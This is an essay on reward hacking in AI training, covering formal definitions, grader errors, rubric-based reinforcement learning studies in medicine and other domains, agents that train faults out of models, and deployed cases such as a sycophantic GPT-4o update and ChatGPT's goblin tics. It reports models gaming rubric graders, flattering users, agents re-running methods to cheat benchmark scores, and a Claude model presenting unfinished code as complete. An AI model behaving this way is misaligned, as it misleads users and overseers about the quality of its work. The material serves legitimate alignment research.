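One might hope to avoid the problem with a score that is simpler than the target but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when this is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model. A proxy and a target are hackable, in their definition, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that:

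$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{target}}(\pi) > J_{\text{target}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average value. Switching from one policy to the other would raise the score but make the behaviour worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

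That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.6, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth more to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all random ones, the proxy and the target are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. For a finite list of policies, a less trivial unhackable proxy exists under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. Language models sample their words at random, so the result for random policies is more relevant to them.

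This standard is very strict because a single disagreement makes a pair hackable, even if training would never come across it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the target under the starting model is hackable if the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the target than the starting model.

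The definitions disagree about a shorter version of the rubric. Suppose the untrained model's answers cover about three criteria and are worth 2.1. With all ten criteria in the rubric, the highest-scoring answer is worth 0, so the rubric is hackable under both definitions. With only six, the highest-scoring answer is worth 2.4, which is better than the starting point, so the rubric is not hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. It is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it scores an answer that covers six criteria above a better one that covers five. Training on it would improve the assistant, but the result would be worse than an assistant whose answers covered only five criteria.

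The harm a grading error does depends on where the error is. *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023), a talk on learning from human feedback, discusses the model of human behaviour that a system uses to infer what people want from their choices. The usual model assumes that people choose what they prefer, with some random noise. Dragan reports that even a tiny error in such a model, "just in the right place", can have a catastrophic effect on what the system infers. A better model of people does guarantee a better result if their choices depend on their preferences in a certain way. She thinks real people probably don't meet this condition, but come close.

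An agent grader's errors can grow in a similar way. Suppose the grader judges 99.9% of answers correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 0.1%, which are worthless. Best-of-n sampling then selects a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one of these, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 answers and 63% of the time with 1,000.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a small grading error without large samples of answers, because each update changes what the model writes next. Suppose the grader overrates a worthless kind of answer that the model gives about one time in a thousand. If each round of training doubled the odds of that answer, it would make up about half of all answers after ten rounds. The same error would do almost no harm on answers that otherwise score badly, because they would still rarely get the top score.

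### Good agreement overall, poor ranking within a prompt

Developers often validate a grader by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this can mislead them. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

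The overall figure is higher because some prompts get good answers from nearly every model and others get poor ones. A grader that gives higher scores to answers on easy prompts will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't identify the best answer to each prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given these figures, a grader that predicted each prompt's average score exactly but ranked the answers to it at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.77. Only about 0.06 of GPT-5's overall correlation of 0.47 comes from distinguishing between answers to the same prompt.

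This distinction matters especially in GRPO, because any part of a grader's score that reflects the difficulty of the prompt cancels out within a group of responses to that prompt. Landesberg tested selection with a fixed grader rather than training, but GRPO also depends on how the grader ranks responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg also compared five graders on the same sample of 500 prompts. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement each grader achieved.

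| Grader | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five, the share of the possible improvement achieved is close to the correlation within a prompt. The best-of-16 calculation with chance errors shows the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality and 71% of the possible gain achieved. But in a small pilot with a different set of answers, a grader with a correlation of 0.70 overall and 0.29 within a prompt achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so that result could easily be due to chance.

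Ties were part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. On a separate set of paired answers, asking it directly which was better raised the improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. But direct comparison isn't a reliable remedy. In a test with four answers to each of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% scoring each answer separately and 12.3% comparing every pair.

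The choice of test answers can also make a grader look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the same GPT-5 grader's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the improvement from 21.0% to 67.2%. A developer who tests a grader on candid answers and blatant flattery may get a similarly reassuring result, but after some training the grader will mostly have to choose between answers that look alike.

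## What do controlled experiments show?

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that models over-trained on an AI's judgements of harmlessness became harsh or fell back on stock reassurance. Later experiments measure this kind of decline more closely. In two studies from 2026, researchers trained models on rubric scores, then had judges not used in the training compare the trained and untrained models. Two other studies from that year report success in using AI agents to train particular faults out of models.

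### Errors by the grader

The softened warning to the man with epilepsy can score well because the grader misreads a criterion, and the teacher's generic answer can score well because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to measure these two problems separately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. They ran GRPO twice on each set, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge. On the model's answers before this training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92%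 of rubric criteria in both domains, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between its scores and the grader's comes from how they read the criteria. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points for each of two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader. The rise fits the falling agreement that Ye and Benton found.

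Training with the weak grader still improved the medical model for a while. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the grader's own score kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

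The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which language models sorted by cause. In 36%, the grader gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related to the requirement but different. A criterion such as "names a weakness and explains how it affects her plan" would be prone to the first error, because the teacher's generic answer names a weakness but explains nothing. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. As training went on, the models seem to have exploited the same kinds of error more often rather than finding new ones.

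Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more the model has learned to follow the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

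A check on that method may help explain what the models learned. When the untrained medical model was given the rubric, the panel scored its answers 0.75. After training with the weak grader, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. It could therefore meet most of the criteria from the start, but couldn't identify which ones applied to a given question. Such a model can raise its score by including anything the rubric might reward.

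### Better with the rubric, worse without it

A more accurate grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7. The last column below gives the change when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench. (They calculated the changes before rounding.)

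| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that required the absence of a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

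The extra errors appear to come from the model making more claims. As the model met more content criteria on a given prompt, its answers contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false didn't change (−0.01). The number still matters because a single false claim in medicine may be enough to do harm.

However, the judges without the rubric followed instructions that favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. They had to rate the qualities in the table, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter one that was fully accurate, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice. They also had no list of what a good answer should cover, so they could have overlooked omissions that judges using the rubric would have caught. Human experts helped check how well the panel applied rubrics, but no patient or doctor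 compared the trained model with the untrained one. Each run used a single random seed, so the size of the decline could differ if the experiment were repeated.

The strong grader reduced this problem too. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the panel's 1.02, apparently because it comes from GPT-5.4 alone.) Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

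### Why adding up criteria invites this

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medical advice, but attributed much of it to how the criteria are combined. The study trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each, and scored them on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave no training rewards, judged both.

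For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. More than half of that fall came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The full text of one test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that verbose text should not distract the user from seeking care.

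Suppose a rubric for this message has ten equally weighted criteria. Three concern urgency (asking the baby's age, naming the signs that call for emergency care, and doing so near the start), four concern care at home, and three concern the causes of fever. A short answer meets all three criteria on urgency and one on home care. A long answer meets one on urgency, three on home care and two on causes. The long answer scores 0.6 and the short one 0.4, although the short one is much more useful to a frightened parent. A model can make up for points lost on urgency, the most important part, by adding general advice, which is easy to generate.

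This incentive was visible before training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward, which was on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need had almost no effect on the reward.

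The proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the product 0. In the fever example, the short answer now earns 0.3 for urgency, and the long one earns nothing because it fails at least one criterion in every group.

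Under the plain sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1. With groups, it adds a lot if the model is likely to meet the rest of the group and very little otherwise. For example, if the model has a 90% chance of meeting each of the other two criteria on urgency, independently, then meeting the third adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24 on average. If it has only a 10% chance of meeting each, meeting the third adds an average of 0.003.

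In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description before training, and the grader gives a single verdict on each description, so no program calculates the product. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent.

The new rubric still adds the group scores together. In one of the study's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the 32 criteria are sorted into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but completes the other three groups would still score 174 out of 233, or about 0.75. Such a score is harder to reach than under the old rubric, but a model can still make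 up for the most important failure with points from the other groups.

Protocol-level rubrics raised the smaller model's appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness rose more, from 29.5 to 45.8. Both models still scored lower on appropriateness than they had before training (54.1 and 62.5), and the smaller model's answers were still more than three times as long as before training.

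In control runs, halving the maximum answer length left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A strong KL penalty raised it to 49.3, but the model gained less than two points of coverage over its starting point. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness to 34.9. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score raised it to 36.7, almost exactly as far as protocol-level rubrics did. The experiments support the claim that scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores does harm in medicine, but they don't show that groups are better than one overall judgement. In science, where the criteria more often require a derivation, only protocol-level rubrics helped much.

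Another control run supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria caused the reversal. The study added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and still scored by plain sum. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, a gain of 8.2 points, close to the 8.9 from grouping alone. Protocol-level rubrics with the extra criterion reached 43.1, so the two changes seem to address partly separate problems. The comparison somewhat favours the extra criterion, though, because that criterion is nearly the same as what the test measures.

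The size of the decline also depends heavily on which model is the judge. With Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8, less than a third of the 28-point drop with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched those of individual physicians slightly less well than the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of agreement), and the gap was widest on complex answers. The medical model got worse according to every judge, but the judges aren't precise enough to support a figure as exact as 28 points.

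### The same training in dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models for dialogue, writing and science with the plain sum, and the results were much better in some of these domains. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote each one. The table gives the trained model's share of the comparisons that had a clear winner. The last column gives the change in appropriateness on four general criteria: whether an answer puts the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain.

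| Domain | Wins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Wins, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% | −28.9 |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 98.6% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, the trained model improved on every measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared 300 pairs of texts and preferred the trained model's text in 292 and the untrained model's in none. Scores also rose with training, from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing benchmark. A developer who ran only this experiment would have good reason to think that rubric training works.

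The study doesn't establish why writing improved. Adding unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, slightly more than in dialogue (17.9) and much more than in science (10.8), so the reward analysis doesn't predict the improvement. One possible reason is that the untrained model had more room to improve in writing, where its appropriateness score was 38.9, the lowest of the four domains. A rubric for a story or an essay may also list things that readers want in the text, whereas a parent with a feverish baby needs one decision and little else. The judges were nearly unanimous, but both are language models and may favour rich, elaborate prose. A panel of human readers would probably have disagreed more.

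The results for dialogue are harder to interpret because the measures conflict. Both judges preferred the trained model, although GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly (99 wins, 81 losses and 114 ties). The trained model also improved from 12.9 to 17.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. Yet appropriateness fell, mostly because the answers contained more unhelpful or repeated material. This can happen because a judge comparing whole answers may prefer a more complete one despite its repetition, whereas the criterion on repetition counts it regardless.

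The graders disagree most in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, yet it marked almost all of the answers it preferred as containing unhelpful or repeated material, while 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers contained none. GPT-5.6-luna graded the same pairs and nearly always chose the untrained model when it found a clear winner. Whether training made these answers worse depends on how much repetition readers will accept for a more complete answer, which the experiment did not measure because no readers took part.

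Dialogue and writing are closer than medical triage to the tact and candour that an assistant needs with the teacher. The results in those two domains count against any general claim that training on summed criteria makes subjective behaviour worse. But none of the four domains tested candour separately, and a judge who prefers fuller answers might also prefer the version of the teacher's feedback that covers everything except October.

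### Agents that train faults out of models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, social bias, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed methods, and applied each one to a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. The agents saw each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

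The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the evaluation calculated how much the new model had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, closed 60% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, so success on one benchmark couldn't make up for no improvement on another, as with a group in a protocol-level rubric. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

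The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and a further benchmark for each fault was hidden from them. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to another to draw out bad behaviour, these methods reduced nearly every fault in conversations of one, three and five turns. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

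These results are broad, but some of the improvements were probably modest. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents' best methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had one attempt per idea, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. The best of 150 noisy scores will be too high on average, for the same reason as the best of 16 answers. Chen and colleagues excluded 26 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating because they re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. The results on the hidden benchmark and in the audits are better evidence, since the agents couldn't select for them directly.

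The improvements may have made the models less reliable at following instructions, which users would notice. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the faults. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for all ten, even though the tests shared their questions and some of their models.

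The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit from its title. They also write there that the methods preserve general capability, whereas the paper's wording is "largely preserves". They add that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works, but a language model grades free-form answers on some of the benchmarks. The paper's narrower wording fits the evidence better, because all ten failures already had public tests.

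*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent guesses which kinds of message cause the behaviour, generates more of them, and uses the results to refine its guesses. It then trains the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), trying up to 30 combinations of settings and data. The experiments mostly used Qwen-2.5-7B and covered sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks.

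For each kind of bad behaviour, A3 also generates messages that call for the opposite response. In the sycophancy data, some users reject a correct answer, while others point out a real mistake. A model that learned never to change its answer would do well with the first group and badly with the second. The political data also include factual questions that the model should answer without hedging. The agent aimed for a failure rate below 5% with as few of these overcorrections as possible.

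On new kinds of message that A3 had generated but not used for training, the sycophancy failure rate was 5.3% and the overcorrection rate was 1.1%. On an external benchmark, sycophancy fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The tests differ, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but the much higher external rate suggests that A3's messages covered only part of the problem. The score on an external test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were weaker. A3 had to devote 85% of the training data to ordinary examples to keep that model from forgetting other skills, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two points.

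The grader in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, had an easier task than the grader of the teacher's feedback. Its instructions specified whether each message should trigger caution and described the expected response, so it didn't have to work out whether a user's objection was correct.

Neither study's main results include ratings from users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for bad behaviour in deployment. Less sycophancy is probably good for users, but a model can stick to the truth and still be cold, long-winded or unhelpful. Even the generic feedback to the teacher would probably pass such a sycophancy test, because it doesn't endorse any false belief she stated.

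### When training helped and when it harmed

| Experiment | What the score rewarded | How the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric training in medicine (both rubric studies) | Mostly content to include, added up | Reinforcement learning on graded answers | Better coverage, worse overall |
| Rubric training in writing | A checklist, added up | Reinforcement learning on graded answers | Better with both judges |
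| Automated researchers | Less of one named fault, on several benchmarks at once | Best of about 150 training methods | Less of the fault, possibly worse at following instructions |
| A3 | Less of one named fault, few overcorrections | Supervised fine-tuning on generated examples | Less of the fault, general ability mostly unchanged |

The successful projects that targeted named faults counted failures directly, while the medical rubrics mostly counted how many of the desired items an answer included. A3 also penalised the opposite failure, which limits how far a model can overcorrect. The rubrics had few such penalties, and none would have lowered the score of an answer to the feverish baby's parent for being ten times too long.

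The amount of selection also differed. Rubric training for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, requires grading 153,600 answers. Every update favours whatever the grader overrates. The automated researchers chose among about 150 methods per fault and saw only scores for whole models. Most of their methods trained the model on its own better answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so a grader's errors were less able to affect individual sentences.

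One comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that this difference matters. Supervised fine-tuning on answers released with the rubric data, each the highest-scoring of six, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while reinforcement learning on the rubric scores lowered it to 26.0. Fine-tuning also produced higher coverage (35.1 against 31.9), so coverage can improve without reducing appropriateness. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model could imitate good answers while the reinforcement-learning model had to find its own, and fine-tuning did worse on some tests outside medicine. Still, choosing the best of six answers once is much milder than hundreds of rounds of training on the same kind of score.

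This account doesn't fully explain why writing improved with the same reinforcement learning and the same plain sum that did harm in medicine. For training to help, the rubric must also reward something close enough to what readers want, across the range of answers that training produces.

The studies also tested for harm in different ways. The rubric studies had judges compare whole answers to ordinary questions, which revealed the decline in medicine. Those models would have counted as successes if judged on coverage alone. The studies of named faults report mainly on the fault and on tests of general ability. A blind comparison of their models' everyday answers with those of the untrained models would show whether the training also made answers worse in ways that users would notice.

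## What has the failure looked like in assistants that people use?

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, users disliked, grew tired of or couldn't trust behaviour that had probably scored well in training. These cases are less well documented than the rubric experiments because the developers have published little about how they calculated the scores. Nobody has traced any of the three with certainty to an agent grader.

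### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI investigated again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4 and found the cause.

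ChatGPT let users choose its personality, and one option was "Nerdy", a playful and enthusiastic mentor. A separate reward encouraged this style during training. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. But GRPO and similar methods train on comparisons between answers to the same task.

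ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The personality's instructions, which were to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, explain part of this. OpenAI also suspected training, because mentions had increased from one release to the next.

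The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and mentioning goblins is an easy way to sound playful because they fit into a metaphor about almost any subject. OpenAI does not say what produced the reward. If it was a language model given a description of the personality, this is a clear case of an agent grader rewarding a visible sign of the quality it was supposed to judge. It could also have been a reward model trained on human choices, or something else.

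Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins rose in samples with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. As an invented example, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers with the instructions, they might also have tripled from 0.4 to 1.2 without them. This pattern would be expected if training had strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins, which the instructions then multiplied.

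OpenAI also describes a loop through the fine-tuning data. Playful answers earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write this way even without the Nerdy instructions. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the answer.

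The loop could keep a habit going after a developer removes the reward that started it. GPT-5.5 offers some support for this, because it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. OpenAI does not report a training run that removed only the reward or only the contaminated examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

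OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding assistant.

The harm to users was mild, and OpenAI notes that some people found the goblins delightful. The case matters more for what it implies about graders. A single goblin in a single answer may be charming, so a grader that rewards it hasn't necessarily misjudged that answer. The fault appears only across many answers. Someone who reads 20 answers a week would meet a goblin about once a year if one answer in a thousand contained one, and about once a week if one in 20 did. A grader that scores each answer separately has no information about how often goblins appear, even if it judges each answer perfectly.

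### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have told a teacher who planned to leave her school in June to resign that afternoon.

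The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In an early assessment, it said the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

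A new reward can weaken an old one even though the old one still gives every answer the same score. Let $p$ be an answer's score on the main reward, $u$ its score on user feedback, and $w$ the weight of user feedback:

$$r = (1-w)\,p + w\,u$$

Suppose a candid answer to the teacher has $p = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, while a flattering one has $p = 0.6$ and $u = 0.9$.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
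|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattering answers outscore candid ones once the weight on the new reward passes one third. Below that point, a developer testing the reward would see candid answers still scoring higher and might conclude that it is harmless. Two new rewards that each favour flattery somewhat could pass this test separately at a weight of 0.2 but fail it together. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself. But not all the changes were rewards, and the company published neither its weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, so its explanation remains a plausible guess.

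Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts and covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the approval process. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users rather than people who ask for advice and get too much praise.

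OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward, so the test was a poor check on that reward. An average of clicks also gives equal weight to a user who enjoyed a compliment and one whom the model encouraged in a bad decision, and the second user may well have clicked thumbs-up too.

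Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on several favourable measurements over this vague impression, which it later called the wrong decision. After monitoring the full release and user feedback for two days, the company concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday and started to restore the old version on the Monday.

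The new reward came from users, so the case is not direct evidence about agent graders, which may err in a different direction. A user who clicks thumbs-up has just read an answer about their own plan or quarrel. An agent grader is not the person being flattered, and it can be instructed to mark flattery down. Training on a model's judgements can also make models too harsh, as happened in Anthropic's early experiments with AI feedback on harmlessness.

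The arithmetic of mixed rewards does apply to agent graders, because it doesn't depend on where a score comes from. When a developer adds an agent grader for warmth to an existing mix, everything else in the mix gets less relative weight. The problem with the A/B test also applies if a developer evaluates a model with a grader that rewards the same things as the training grader.

The distinction between users and models is also blurry. No user reads the many answers that a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably needed a model to predict what users would have clicked. OpenAI doesn't say how it did this or what produced the main reward. An automated judge may previously have helped keep the flattery in check.

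### Unfinished work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long projects. He often thought he was making good progress, then found that the models had done much less than their reports implied. The models skipped difficult parts of a task, stopped early, and presented the result as complete.

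For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had carried out the conversion, it answered that it had not.

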